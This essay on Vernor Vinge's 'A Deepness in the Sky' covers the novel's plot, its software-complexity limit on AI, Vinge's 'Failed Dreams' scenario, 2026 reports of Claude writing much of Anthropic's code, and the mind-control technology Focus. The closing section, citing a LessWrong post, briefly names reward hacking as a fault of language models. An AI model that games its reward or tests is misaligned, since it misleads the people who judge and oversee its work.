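# Vernor Vinge's A Deepness in the Sky: Focus, localizers and a failed Singularity

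## The story and its setting

*A Deepness in the Sky* is a 1999 science fiction novel by the American mathematician and writer Vernor Vinge. Two human fleets, one of traders and one from a society that enslaves minds, travel to a star that goes dark for two centuries at a time. They come because aliens live on its only planet. The story takes place thousands of years from now, and nobody has yet built a machine as intelligent as a person. This is an odd future for Vinge to have chosen, because outside fiction he is best known for predicting in 1993 that technology would produce superhuman intelligence within thirty years.

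### Vernor Vinge and the Singularity

Vinge (1944–2024) grew up in an academic family, took a doctorate in mathematics at the University of California, San Diego, and taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University until 2000, when he retired to write full-time. He published his first story in 1965. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* dates his reputation from *True Names* (1981), a novella about hackers who meet in an early version of cyberspace. He died of Parkinson's disease on 20 March 2024, the trade magazine Locus reported in *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024).

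Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. The paper predicts "the imminent creation by technology of entities with greater than human intelligence". Vinge called this event the Singularity, a point past which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He argued by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try things out in their heads. A mind that ran such trials much faster still would be as far from us as we are from the animals, and it could also create an even more intelligent successor in less time. Vinge saw four ways to reach superhuman intelligence: a computer that becomes superhumanly intelligent, a large network that does so together with its users, an interface so intimate that the user counts as superhuman,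 or a biological improvement of the human intellect. He wrote that he would be surprised if the Singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030.

A tool AI answers questions or does set tasks for a user and does not pursue goals of its own. Vinge did not believe that a superhumanly intelligent machine could be a tool AI. He wrote that it would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

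### The Zones of Thought

A forecast like this makes the future hard for a novelist to write about. Vinge wrote in the same paper that authors of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out what technology may do, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". Galactic empires had once seemed a safe subject for them, but now even an interplanetary empire seemed to belong to beings no human author could describe.

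Jo Walton, a science fiction novelist herself, thinks the Singularity is "completely kooky", but in *A Finite Future* (2011) she traces the whole setting of the novel to Vinge's belief in it. He wanted to write about people having adventures in spaceships, so he needed a reason why the Singularity had not swept them away. His solution was the Zones of Thought, a galaxy in which physical law caps intelligence and speed more tightly towards the centre. Around the core lie the Unthinking Depths, where not even human-level thought is possible. Next comes the Slow Zone, which contains Earth. People can think there as they do in reality, but human-level AI and faster-than-light travel are impossible. Both become possible in the Beyond, further out, and past the Beyond lies the Transcend, the home of minds that resemble gods. (Walton puts superhuman AI only in the Transcend; SF Encyclopedia has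 it starting in the Beyond.)

All of *A Deepness in the Sky* happens in the Slow Zone, and none of its characters know that the Zones exist. They have never been anywhere else, so they assume its limits are laws of nature. They use the name "Failed Dreams" for the things that generations of engineers have tried and failed to build, including AI.

Readers of *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) already know about the Zones, because Vinge explained them there. *A Deepness in the Sky*, the second novel in the series, is a prequel. The third, *The Children of the Sky* (2011), continues the first novel's story about ten years later. The publisher's blurb, SF Encyclopedia and Amy Harlib's review in Strange Horizons set the prequel 30,000 years before *A Fire Upon the Deep*, while Fantasy Literature's *A Deepness in the Sky by Vernor Vinge* gives 20,000. The plot doesn't depend on the number. The two books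 share only one character, Pham Nuwen, and a newcomer can start with either.

### The plot

Humans in this future have settled many planets, where civilisations repeatedly flourish and collapse. In an April 1999 review, reposted as *Birthday Review* (2018), Rich Horton identifies three inventions the setting depends on: ramships that reach about three tenths of the speed of light, lifespans of about 500 years, and near-perfect suspended animation, or coldsleep. These allow the Qeng Ho (pronounced "Chung Ho", after the Chinese admiral Zheng He) to live by interstellar trade. They broadcast technical knowledge to anyone listening, because civilisations that have recovered from collapse make better customers.

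The OnOff star is dark for 215 of every 250 years. It has four solid diamond asteroids and one planet, Arachna, where even the air freezes during the dark. Radio signals from Arachna have drawn two human expeditions. The humans call the inhabitants Spiders because of how they look, and suspect that the Spiders descend from a starfaring race, which would make the planet the greatest treasure the Qeng Ho have ever found.

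The Qeng Ho arrive first, about a year before the star will relight. The Emergents, an authoritarian society newly recovered from a collapse, follow close behind with slower ships but about twice the tonnage. Their leader, Tomas Nau, is a smooth liar who invites the Qeng Ho traders to a banquet.

The opening chapters, which the publisher posted online as *Read Two Chapters From Vernor Vinge’s A Deepness in the Sky* (2023), show this dinner through Ezr Vinh, a nineteen-year-old apprentice whose family owns part of the expedition. He is there with Trixia Bonsol, a linguist from the planet Triland whom he hopes to marry. She has noticed turns of speech that only people used to owning other people would use. The paintings on the walls also bother her, because they are exact down to the single thread of grass and she is sure that no happy person made them. Ezr reasonably objects that technical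 people make bad slaves, since things fall apart without their wholehearted cooperation, but the Emergents have found a way around this problem.

The traders' leaders disagree about what to do. Some want to go home, some want to strike first, and others want to keep the two fleets' operations separate and contact the Spiders early, reasoning that there is less to gain from treachery when three parties are involved. The captain sends for Ezr, who has no vote but is the only owner aboard for two of the ships, and Ezr advises them to stay and keep their guard up. But at the banquet the Emergents infected their guests with mindrot, a brain infection that was once a plague on the Emergents' own world, and they time their ambush for when the symptoms begin. The Emergents win, but the fighting leaves neither fleet able to reach another star, as Kirkus Reviews (1999) noted.

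So the Emergents and their Qeng Ho captives wait in orbit until the Spiders have an industry that can repair starships. The wait takes decades, and most of the crew spend long stretches of it in coldsleep. Meanwhile, the Emergents use mindrot mainly to produce Focus, a lasting obsession with one speciality that turns a person into a skilled and obedient tool. They do this to many of the Qeng Ho, and to Trixia, who becomes a translator of the Spiders' language. They call these people "zipheads" and keep everyone else under surveillance.

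Anne Reynolt, the severe red-haired director who runs the Focused, promises Ezr that Focus can be reversed, and uses his hopes for Trixia to make him the Emergents' go-between with his own people. Ritser Brughel, Nau's second, is the head of security and a sadist. Qiwi Lisolet, a brilliant and irritating fourteen-year-old when the fleets meet, grows up in captivity and becomes Nau's lover without knowing what he is. Walton points out that the conquered traders' black market also slowly "corrupts" the Emergents, who had no habit of trade.

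On Arachna, the Spiders are going through something close to our twentieth century. They have always survived the dark by hibernating underground, in shelters they call deepnesses. Sherkaner Underhill, a wildly inventive genius, designs a suit that lets soldiers move about in the cold, and uses it in a raid on an enemy's supplies. The raid's success leaves him free to pursue his own ideas. According to Brown's summary in *Science Fiction with Something for Everyone* (2017), he wants nuclear power to keep his people awake through the dark years, and one day to carry them off the planet, to "a deepness in the sky". He and his wife, the intelligence chief Victory Smith, also have children out of season with the star, which breaks a religious taboo and gives a rival nation a cause to exploit. By the time the next dark approaches, the Spiders have nuclear weapons and several reasons to hate each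 other.

The Spider chapters have a cosy, storybook feel, with English-sounding names and homely rooms. This is part of the plot, though for a long time it looks like a weakness. The reader sees the Spiders through the Focused translators, who have deliberately made them easy to like. When humans finally land, the airy rooms turn out to be dark and the stairs turn out to be ladders, as Walton describes in *So High, So Low, So Many Things to Know* (2011).

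One of the captives, a boastful old man called Pham Trinli whom nobody takes seriously, is really Pham Nuwen, the most revered figure in Qeng Ho history. The fleet's captain had found him aged and broken on Triland. Pham knows of powers hidden in the Qeng Ho's software. He recruits Ezr and, with the help of dust-sized sensing devices called localizers, turns the Emergents' own security systems against them. But all his life he has wanted an interstellar empire that could stop civilisations from collapsing, and he thinks Focus is what he needs to build it. Ezr works this out and confronts him. Pham, who has by then seen the victims up close, admits that Focus does too much harm to justify using it.

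Nau plans to trick the Spiders into a nuclear war and take power over whatever remains. As the crisis breaks, Pham and Ezr act on their plot against him, and it emerges that a small group of Spiders has also been conspiring. These Spiders have known about the humans for years and have been secretly influencing them through Trixia and the other translators. The Spiders had reasonably assumed that the Focused were AIs in revolt. Together, the humans and Spiders bring down the Emergent rulers.

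The surviving humans then open trade talks with the Spiders. Pham announces that he will free all the Focused throughout the Emergents' three-planet civilisation. If he survives, he plans to travel to the centre of the galaxy, where he expects to find whoever made the OnOff star. Readers of *A Fire Upon the Deep* know that this is the wrong direction, because thought is impossible at the centre and the powers he has dreamed of lie outwards. According to SF Encyclopedia, the whole story takes place right beside the border of the Beyond.

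### Awards and reception

The book won three prizes in 2000. In July it won the John W. Campbell Memorial Award, with Greg Bear's *Darwin's Radio* in second place, as Locus reported in *Campbell, Sturgeon Awards Winners* (2000). It won the Prometheus Award, for the best libertarian science fiction novel, on 1 September and the Hugo Award for best novel the next day. Vinge was a natural winner of the Prometheus. In his speech, which the prize's newsletter printed in *Prometheus Award Presentation* (2000), he said that a colleague had lent him David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom* in 1980 and that he then spent weeks rethinking every social question in its terms.

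The first reviews were warm. Publishers Weekly's review, *Deepness in the Sky* (1999), correctly predicted a Hugo nomination, and Kirkus Reviews called the novel a "chilling, spellbinding dramatization of the horrors of slavery and mind control". William Stoddard, whose review *A Deepness in the Sky* appeared in the spring of 1999, read it as a contest between a culture that considers trade a virtue and one that considers it a vice, and enjoyed that the Emergents have a Director of Human Resources. Horton loved the book but complained that the plot needs a few coincidences and that villains this wicked should simply have killed the people they suspected. A later reviewer, at Fantasy Literature, listened to all 28 hours of the audiobook and found it a chore from about halfway through.

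## Why the Singularity never comes

The characters in *A Deepness in the Sky* blame the lack of AI on software, which has grown too complex for anyone to master. They don't know about the Zones, which readers of *A Fire Upon the Deep* will recognize as a second explanation. Physics rules out human-level machines in this part of the galaxy, however good the programmers are.

### What the characters can't know

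An engineer in the Slow Zone who tries to build a mind sees the project grow, become tangled and fail, but can't tell from the failure whether the problem is very hard or impossible. After a few thousand years of such failures, people reasonably stop trying.

Vinge also described the limit in terms of software. In a 1999 Salon interview, *Vernor Vinge, online prophet*, he called the book a look at a universe where "the technological optimists are not right". Computers there never get past a certain level, and "very large software problems can't be solved". He suspected that most people thought they already lived in such a universe. He disagreed, but he considered software complexity the main obstacle to building intelligent computers.

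Vinge also had a more mundane reason for limiting the computers in *A Deepness in the Sky*. In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, he had given a galaxy of civilisations something much like Usenet, the discussion groups of the early internet. A prequel with its own World Wide Web would have looked absurd, so he left out anything that resembled the internet.

Vinge told Jayme Lynn Blaschke in a 2003 interview that the Zones were a "gimmick" that gave him "a very tunable restriction on progress". So of the two explanations, he meant only the software one as a serious possibility for the real world.

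Jo Walton, writing for Reactor, thinks the book has a happy ending but becomes a tragedy for people who have read the earlier novel, because they know what the characters don't. She compares Pham's departure for the galactic centre with the end of the film *Far from Heaven*, in which the black hero boards a train towards the segregated South of the 1950s. A train in the other direction could have taken him to Montreal, where he could have married the white heroine. John Clute makes a similar point in his SF Encyclopedia entry, calling the effect "dramatic irony". He applies it to the Spiders as well, since their great inventor will never hear of the nearby Beyond, where he "might have found joy".

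One of the Spiders comes close to the truth after studying the humans for almost twenty years. This Spider pities them because "their imagination is trapped in a cage they can't even see" (quoted in Goodreads' *A Deepness in the Sky Quotes*). The Spider is talking about habits of mind, but there is also a real limit on what the humans can achieve. The Spiders are subject to it too, though they haven't yet had time to reach it.

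### Programmer-archaeologists

A flashback to Pham Nuwen's youth shows what it is like to live with the software problem. Pham grew up in a castle on Canberra, a colony that had fallen back to something like the Middle Ages. He joins a Qeng Ho ship and spends years training as a programmer-archaeologist, a specialist who finds and adapts programs from thousands of years of old code. The scene is a favourite among programmers, and akkartik's blog post *Software archeology in a mature programming environment* (2014) consists almost entirely of it.

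The ship's network reminds Pham of the rubbish heap behind his castle, which had the wrecks of flying machines at the bottom, except that the heap was cleaner and the old programs still run. Some of them date from before humans left Earth, five thousand years earlier. People wrote them for very different situations and later generations added new layers on top, so occasionally two layers conflict and somebody dies. The most common accidents in spaceflight come from "ancient, misused programs finally getting their revenge".

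The ship's clock is an example. The Qeng Ho count time in seconds, and they believe they count from the moment a human first stood on the Moon. Under many layers of corrections there is a little program that runs a counter, and its zero actually falls about fifteen million seconds after the landing, when one of the first computer operating systems started its own count. Mashey (2004), in *Languages, Levels, Libraries, and Longevity*, identifies the operating system as Unix, whose clocks count from 1 January 1970. The arithmetic works, since there are about 14 million seconds between Neil Armstrong's first step and that date. (Another version of the passage also circulates, with "some hundred million seconds", which would be more than three years.)

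Pham says they should rewrite all the software. His crewmate Sura, who has spent four days chasing a fault in the coldsleep system, replies that people have done it. Bret, another crew member, corrects her, saying that people have only tried. Pham and a thousand friends would need about a century to reproduce just the fleet's system code. Their new system would have its own inconsistencies and would still clash with all the old applications that somebody might need one day.

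Sura calls this a "mature programming environment". Hardware has reached its final limit, programmers have had centuries to write code, and there is now more important code than anyone can put in order. At best, a programmer can understand the general layering and know how to search. Sura has just done such a search herself. The ship is short of the fluid that cools the coldsleep coffins, so she wants to move them next to the hull, where they can radiate their heat away. She has no software for that, but five hundred years ago, after a war in another system, somebody with the same problem hacked together a program that does almost exactly what she needs.

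John Mashey, who worked on Unix at Bell Labs in the 1970s, takes the scene seriously. He thinks that anything successful builds up so much code around it that it may never go away. He writes that someone in the year 7000 will "quite possibly" still be puzzling over a Unix timer routine.

### No silver bullet

The computer scientist Alex Groce reviewed the novel as a book about software engineering. He says other science fiction novels may also have this as a major topic, but he is certain that Vinge's is the most prominent. He reads the plot as depending on the idea that a famous essay by Fred Brooks is correct "with a vengeance".

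In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) argued that no single development would bring even a tenfold improvement in software productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. He separated the accidental difficulties of programming, which come from tools such as slow machines or clumsy languages, from the essential ones. These come from the thing the programmer is trying to describe, a large structure of interlocking concepts in which no two parts are alike.

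Brooks's main argument is arithmetic. If a fraction *a* of all the work is accidental, a perfect tool that eliminated it would make programmers 1/(1 − *a*) times as productive. If half the work is accidental, they become twice as productive. A tenfold gain would require *a* to be nine tenths, and he doubted that it was still so high, because high-level languages and other past breakthroughs had already removed the worst accidental difficulties.

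In "No Silver Bullet", Fred Brooks considered AI as a possible silver bullet for software development and rejected it. He wrote that the hard thing about building software is "deciding what to say, not saying it". He also found it hard to imagine how a machine could generate ordinary programs from a statement of the problem.

Bret's case against rewriting illustrates what Brooks called conformity. A lot of a program's complexity comes from the other systems it has to work with, so redesigning that program alone can't remove it. Sura's working method, which the Qeng Ho have taken as far as it will go, matches Brooks's view that the most radical way to construct software is to buy what already exists instead.

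But Vinge is much gloomier than Brooks, whose claim covered only a single invention in a single decade. Brooks expected steady, disciplined work to add up to a tenfold gain. In the novel, thousands of years of steady work have added up to a bigger mess. Groce says that AI seems to be Vinge's only plausible silver bullet, but programmers can't build AI because the software is too complex, and they can't manage that complexity without AI. The only way around this that anyone has found is to use human minds instead, which is why Focus tempts Pham.

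Groce also mentions computer scientists who call the setting unrealistic because they think some existing technique is already the silver bullet. He doesn't seem persuaded, and I'm not sure that people who favour a particular technique should judge whether it is one.

### The Age of Failed Dreams

Vinge later turned the novel's background into a scenario for the real future, which he called the "Age of Failed Dreams". He presented it most fully in February 2007, at a seminar of the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. Most of the phrase comes from the novel. Prometheus (1999), the Prometheus Award's newsletter, interviewed Vinge in November 1999 and asked about the book's discussion of "the failed dreams". Vinge answered that it also referred to our own time. He said that if the Singularity didn't happen, people in 70 years or so would probably look back on the technology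 that enthusiasts were promising as failed dreams.

The idea is older than the novel. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), a version of the paper that predicted the Singularity, Vinge asked what the signs would be if it were not coming. He was then mostly worried about hardware. If a brain had far more computing power than people believed, computers would fall short of it, and hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed for further progress.

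By 2005 Vinge had moved the blame to software. In *Talk for USENIX'05*, given to a conference of systems programmers that April, he proposed a counterpart to Moore's Law, the steady exponential growth in hardware performance, and named it after Murphy. Under this law, the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware. Going from a thousandfold to a millionfold improvement in hardware would therefore only double the gain in software. Vinge called the resulting future "Legacy Software Forever" and gave his novel as the example, set thousands of years after hardware and software had both stopped improving. In September, in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he told another audience to expect old software "thousands of years deep".

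Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, set out how this might come about:

1. Writing software remains a job for software engineers. Projects that try to use the growing power of the hardware fail more and more spectacularly, until no amount of money can disguise it.
2. Attempts at total automation fail worst. Human air traffic controllers occasionally run two aircraft into each other, but a bug in an automatic system could bring a dozen to the same point.
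3. Since nobody can make proper use of better hardware, demand for it falls. Manufacturers slow down and Moore's Law fails, even if no physical barrier is in sight.
4. Materials science stagnates as well, partly because it depended on each new generation of computers.
5. Strong AI, meaning machines with general intelligence like a person's, never arrives. Neither do the advances that would have needed its help, such as nanotechnology that can assemble almost anything from molecules.

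Simple, regular hardware such as data storage would stagnate last, so people would end up with superb entertainment and enormous databases they couldn't properly use. Vinge pictured old nerds in nursing homes in 2040, still asking where the Singularity was.

The fall in demand is the weakest step. It depends on buyers wanting faster machines mainly for ambitious software, but many might be happy to pay for better games and films. The beginning of the story was easier to believe in 2007. Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), a summary of the evening, mentions billion-dollar software projects at the FBI and the US tax service that didn't run.

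Vinge added a note to his slides, for anyone who came across them out of context, saying that he still regarded the Singularity as "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome". Vinge (2010) repeated this at an AI conference and kept to the dates he had given in 1993.

### The Wheel of Time

Vinge saw three ways the next tens of thousands of years might go if humanity got through a century of failed dreams. In "A Return to MADness", named after the Cold War doctrine of mutually assured destruction, environmental stress pushes nations back into a nuclear standoff, and one "bad afternoon" ends civilisation. In the more hopeful "The Golden Age", population falls peacefully to about three billion, education spreads, and long-lived people care about the distant future because they expect to be there.

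In the "Wheel of Time" scenario, disasters keep happening even to people who plan well, and civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. Vinge cited *A Deepness in the Sky* here, alongside two nonfiction works about recovery from catastrophe, and described it as a story in which archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" are the people who matter most in the long run. He wished he had more and better references, since nobody really knows how deep such cycles would go or how long they would last. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary, he called this scenario the most probable of the three, but in his own notes he wrote only that he found it much more plausible than the Golden Age.

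The novel also borrows from the Golden Age. Its people's long lives don't save their civilisations, but distance helps. Vinge argued in the talk that settlements away from Earth were the best hope for long-term survival, partly because many separate societies could learn from each other's mistakes by radio. The Qeng Ho's broadcasts let societies learn from each other in roughly this way.

In the Prometheus interview, Vinge explained why a rich, educated and peaceful civilisation might still fall. He thought the world of the novel was "about as good as things could get if hardware progress levels off", but that an unchanging utopia, like a tyranny, may be hard to sustain. His example of such a fall is Namqem, a civilisation in the novel with hundreds of millions of people who understand free trade and have thousands of years of history to learn from. He deliberately gave it no invasion or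 natural disaster.

Namqem fails because its people use their resources more efficiently every year, for instance by keeping no more stock than they need, and each improvement removes some slack. Eventually a small breakdown can spread everywhere. They know about this danger and hope to work their way out of it. Interest groups also use their freedom to win special rules for themselves, which makes the society harder to change. Vinge credited this idea about interest groups to an economist whose name he couldn't remember; it sounds like Mancur Olson. Elsewhere, new inventions might restore some of the slack, but in the Slow Zone there are hardly any left to make.

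The Qeng Ho arrive to help Namqem, and Vinge was willing to believe that Pham saved a few billion lives there. But he noticed that if Pham had repaired everything perfectly, Namqem would have been heading for the same disaster again. Vinge called this "a very discouraging conclusion" and said he prayed it wasn't true. He admitted that it was also partly a storytelling device, because he needed to show readers how reasonable people could fail. Other worlds in the novel fall in nastier ways, including through total surveillance.

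In *So High, So Low, So Many Things to Know*, Walton admires this part of the book because most people assume that technological progress will continue.

### The symptoms in 2026

Vinge's list of symptoms is specific enough to check, and by late 2026 the real world has departed from it at the first step, where software was supposed to remain the work of engineers. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports that the AI model Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributions at Anthropic, its developer, in September 2026. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

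The volume of code is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic doesn't specify what counts as a contribution, and forty-five times as much code could just be one of the symptoms Vinge listed in his USENIX talk, "more and more software bloat with less and less payoff". A better measure is how much of the thinking the machine does. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that by August Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, up from none in February. "Leading" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. That includes not only what Brooks called saying it, but also at least some of deciding what to say.

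Demand for hardware hasn't fallen either. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) calls Anthropic's infrastructure commitments "colossal" and counts them among the risks to the company's stability. Better software has increased demand for hardware, the reverse of the spiral Vinge described.

Claude does not yet work completely on its own. About 90% of Anthropic's research and development involves what the company calls "collaboration" with Claude, in which the model does large parts of the work under close human direction. Huamani could not tell from the company's disclosure how close Anthropic believes it is to recursive self-improvement, the point at which a model can build its successor by itself. Anthropic has since said it is close to a threshold of drastically faster progress, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic*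 (2026).

The software explanation seems wrong to assume that people would have to write a mind the way they write a payroll system. Today's models are neural networks that learn from data, so no engineer has to design or even understand the whole. Vinge had seen this possibility in his USENIX talk, where he listed neural networks, and programming as "training/teaching", among the signs of an approaching Singularity. Even Brooks wrote that the brain's secret is that it is "grown, not built", although he was recommending that people add to their programs bit by bit.

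Vinge wrote the novel as a "what if" and expected the opposite, so none of this refutes it. In the Slow Zone, neural networks would presumably have hit the same ceiling as everything else. But programmers' inability to cope with complexity is now much less likely to give us a future like the novel's. Growth could still level off for some other reason, and Vinge's deadline of 2030 hasn't passed. AI-written programs still run on top of the old layers of code, and Mashey's Unix timer may well survive to the year 7000, with machines studying the old code instead of people.

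## Focus: people made into thinking tools

Nobody in the Slow Zone can build an artificial mind, so the Emergents adapt human ones. Kara.Reviews' *Review of A Deepness in the Sky* calls Focus "a substitute for the lack of high-performance computing", and for most of the novel it works very well. The Focused pilot the Emergents' ships, write their programs and translate an alien language. But Focus helps bring down the Emergents, because the translators end up working with the aliens they are supposed to spy on.

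### How Focus works

When the book was new, Douglas Muir's *Vinge's Focus Virus* (1999) started a long Usenet argument about Focus, in which readers examined the details closely.

Focus begins with a mindrot infection, which doesn't take hold in everyone. Many of the captured Qeng Ho fall ill and then recover completely. Elisabeth Carey noted in the discussion that the Emergents had met resistant people before, but never in such a high proportion. In everyone else the infection stays in the brain, where technicians can control it with a device like an MRI scanner. The device acts on molecules that respond to magnetic fields to make the mindrot release neurotoxins at chosen points in the brain, which lets the technicians fix the person's attention on a single speciality. This works best when the speciality is something the person already did well and cared about.

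A secondary Focus on obedience is easy to add, and this makes the Focused convenient slaves. Carey thought they would need some of it in any case, because they won't look after themselves and so have to obey somebody who will.

Looking after the Focused is a lot of work. They need the scanner to stay Focused, and people to make them eat, wash and sleep. One reader recalled a technician in the novel who is proud that only a quarter of his charges have injured their hands. The infection can also run away, or get out of the technicians' control. Tony Zbaraschuk thought this happened partly because Focused people working on the same problem went in different directions and their disputes escalated.

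In return, the Emergents get extraordinary concentration. Zbaraschuk argued that Focus only lets people use their existing ability to the full, but Muir thought "superhuman" was sometimes the right word. A Focused guard could watch a set of screens for sixteen hours a day, every day for a year, without his attention wandering. The Focused are also suited to translation, programming and scientific research, but not to work that requires dealing with people or weighing one kind of concern against another. Muir's most unpleasant example was a Focused mother who would let her child starve while she worked on her program.

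Ali Lin, Qiwi's father, shows both the talent and the damage. He designs a park for the Emergents. When Pham destroys it in a disaster that threatens everyone's lives, Ali starts thinking about a new kind of low-gravity garden. Muir took this as evidence that the Focused can be creative. Lydia Nickerson replied that a man who sees only gardening in a catastrophe isn't flexible. Qiwi can get her father's attention only by making the right remark about his work at the right moment.

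Anne Reynolt is the main exception among managers because she is Focused herself. She fought the Emergents for fifteen years and lost. They had meant to make her a sexual slave until Tomas Nau's uncle wondered whether they could Focus her on something more demanding. She now manages the other Focused for them.

Focus can be reversed, but the person may lose memories or personality, or die. Reynolt warns that if she fully reversed Trixia's Focus, Trixia would "lose knowledge she's gained, probably her born language talent". So Trixia's Focus is only partly reversed, and she wants to go on studying the Spiders. Muir thought she seemed perfectly happy. Matthew Hunter answered that years in an altered state had changed her without her consent, whether or not she was worse off. Her wish to continue is also hard to weigh, since the Emergents gave her the obsession.

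### Trixia and the translators

Trixia was already a linguist, so the Emergents Focus her on the Spiders' language. She types in a cell, watching a display that visitors can't see. She and the other translators turn the Spiders' broadcasts into natural, readable human speech. The broadcasts include a children's science programme and a public debate in which Sherkaner Underhill takes part.

Translating the Spiders' language takes much more than a dictionary. Trixia once uses "plaid" as the name of a colour. Muir took this as a sign that she understood the Spiders' bodies as well as their words. But Nickerson pointed out that she can't explain the choice, and Ezr has to defend it instead.

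The translators also gave the Spider chapters their storybook charm. In *So High, So Low, So Many Things to Know*, Jo Walton compares these Spiders to animals dressed up in a children's book. They have a university town called Princeton, and readers can easily forget their maws and eating-hands. The translators' "nooks" are really chimneys with lairs at the top. One of Walton's readers complained that Princeton made the Spiders too human, and another replied that this was the point.

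By then the translators are in secret contact with the Spiders. Vinge hides this so well that many readers missed it, and people on Usenet reconstructed it afterwards. Ethan Merritt remembered that when Underhill's students set up their first microwave link, they noticed that they seemed to be hitting a second receiver. David Eppstein thought the most important clue was a small transmission from the translators back to the Spiders' network at the end of the debate. Underhill also takes an interest in steganography, the hiding of messages inside other data, and spends years on an obsession called "videomancy". Walton has reread the book and still isn't sure how the two sides talked.

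The best clue is in a conversation between Trixia and Ezr. He tells her that she is a human being, not a machine, and she doesn't react until ten or fifteen seconds later, when she looks up in surprise and asks, "Really? I'm not a machine?" A reader commenting on Walton's essay worked out why. The human base is about five light-seconds from Arachna, so a signal takes about ten seconds to get there and back, and the question comes from a Spider who thought he was talking to an automatic translator.

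The Spiders make considerable sacrifices to keep this contact secret. When some of Underhill's children are kidnapped, he says he has the computers and the microwave link to get them back, and his wife gently tells him that he can only do so much. In another comment on the essay, the economist Brad DeLong reads her answer as an order not to use Trixia, even to rescue the children.

Reynolt notices that somebody is interfering with the Focused but doesn't know who. Pham is tampering with the Emergents' systems at the same time, which must have given the Spiders some cover.

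### Pham's choice

Pham's first close look at what the Focused can do staggers him, and he calls their attention to detail "inhuman". Minds that never tire of one small part of a huge system might hold together the empire he has always wanted. He even imagines a society with a few "loving slaves" devoted to the common good.

Tomas Nau admires the historical Pham Nuwen and likes to compare himself to him, not knowing that the old man in his fleet is Pham. For a while the two men seem uncomfortably alike. According to Kara.Reviews, Pham finally differs from Nau because he knows when to give up a dream, and he is lucky to have an idealist like Ezr beside him.

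Ezr has spent years visiting a woman who barely notices him. He hates Focus itself and wouldn't accept it under a better master or for a nobler purpose. Pham yields to him and gives up Focus because of what it does to its victims. He still believes in the empire, and as far as he knows, Focus would have worked.

### Could people choose it?

Muir wasn't convinced that Pham had to give up Focus. The Emergents never ask for volunteers and rarely free anyone, so their crimes don't show that Focus is evil in itself. He knew researchers, programmers and artists who would probably accept a year or two of it if they had a decent chance of coming out intact. He proposed spreading a vaccine first, so that nobody could use mindrot as a weapon, and then allowing Focus for unvaccinated volunteers. The law would limit it to two years and require informed consent, a cooling-off period and a guardian.

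He imagined Microsoft offering a new graduate half a million dollars to spend two years debugging Windows, with a 1% risk of madness or death and a 5% risk of memory loss or major personality change. He expected plenty of 22-year-olds to be tempted. He may well be right, but he made up the percentages. Nickerson objected that nobody knows Reynolt's success rate, and that the few characters readers see recover are not a fair sample.

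Muir also thought that the world might have no choice but to adopt Focus, because any business or country that used it would "quickly outcompete one that does not". This is hard to reconcile with his promise to keep Focus rare. Hunter said that having only a small number of Focused people would be unstable, because any use of Focus would pressure competitors to use it too.

It is less clear whether Focus would win such a competition. Nickerson guessed that keeping one Focused person healthy would take about one ordinary person's work. If so, Focus is worthwhile only in a society that places little value on human life. The novel doesn't settle this, but the Emergents arrive in slower ships than the Qeng Ho and need an ambush to beat them.

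Mary Kuhner, who worked in a genetics laboratory, had seen something a little like Focus. When her department's computers stopped working, scientists poured out of their rooms, and many seemed to find it painful that they couldn't continue. She wondered whether a society that relied on Focus would develop self-reinforcing obsessions that crowded out things it needed to survive.

Muir suggested giving the Focused good goals, such as feeding the poor of Calcutta. Kuhner replied that an effective plan would almost surely start with overthrowing the government of India. Muir then imagined a supervisor who rejected one terrible plan after another until the Focused person came up with better rice and small loans. Kuhner answered that the Focused would always be certain they were right, and that a supervisor who could reproduce their reasoning wouldn't need them. Muir also suggested, half joking,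 that somebody be Focused on ethics and given a club. A reader called Thomas was horrified, because she could still be wrong and nobody could stop her without deadly force.

Zbaraschuk was more worried about stagnation. New ideas often come from mixing fields, and a society that Focused its brightest people on their own subjects would lose that mixing. Focused researchers could also spend years pursuing a wrong idea. He thought the Emergents might have discovered the Spiders' plot if more of their people had been thinking about the Spiders and fewer had been obsessed with them. Muir doubted it, since nobody was looking for a plot and he hadn't predicted it himself.

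Nancy Lebovitz imagined a society in which every family was expected to have one or two children Focused to provide an income for the rest. No law would have to force them. Walton made a similar point in 2011. Some readers had said they would use Focus if it were voluntary and reversible, but employers might stop hiring anyone who wouldn't "volunteer". Hunter objected that volunteers couldn't enforce the agreement once they were Focused. When their time was up, they would probably say they had to finish their work, then sign whatever their employer put in front of them.

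Muir's safeguards don't really deal with this. A guardian might refuse to sign, but in Lebovitz's society the guardian would be a parent who needs the money.

### The Focused as AI

Readers have compared the Focused with computers since the book came out. In the 1999 discussion, Damien Neil suggested that Focus was a believable way to have computers that behave like those in television science fiction. This idea is close to tool AI, but Neil wrote only a couple of sentences about it, and the comparison with real AI systems seems to be recent.

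Gordon Seidoh Worley, who writes about AI safety, compared Focus to large language models (LLMs) in *LLMs Through the Eyes of Vinge*, a May 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong. LLMs are the systems behind today's chatbots, and they learn from enormous amounts of text. Worley sees Focus as a technology for turning people into something like them. The Focused do much of the same work, and he thinks they have some of the same faults, namely hallucinations, reward hacking and training bias, but these three comparisons are not equally good.

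A hallucination is false output from a model that reads as fluently as a true statement. The translators deliberately invented the bright, airy rooms on Arachna, so the rooms aren't hallucinations, despite the strong resemblance. A Focused scientist who is certain of a wrong answer would be a closer parallel, though people without mindrot can be too.

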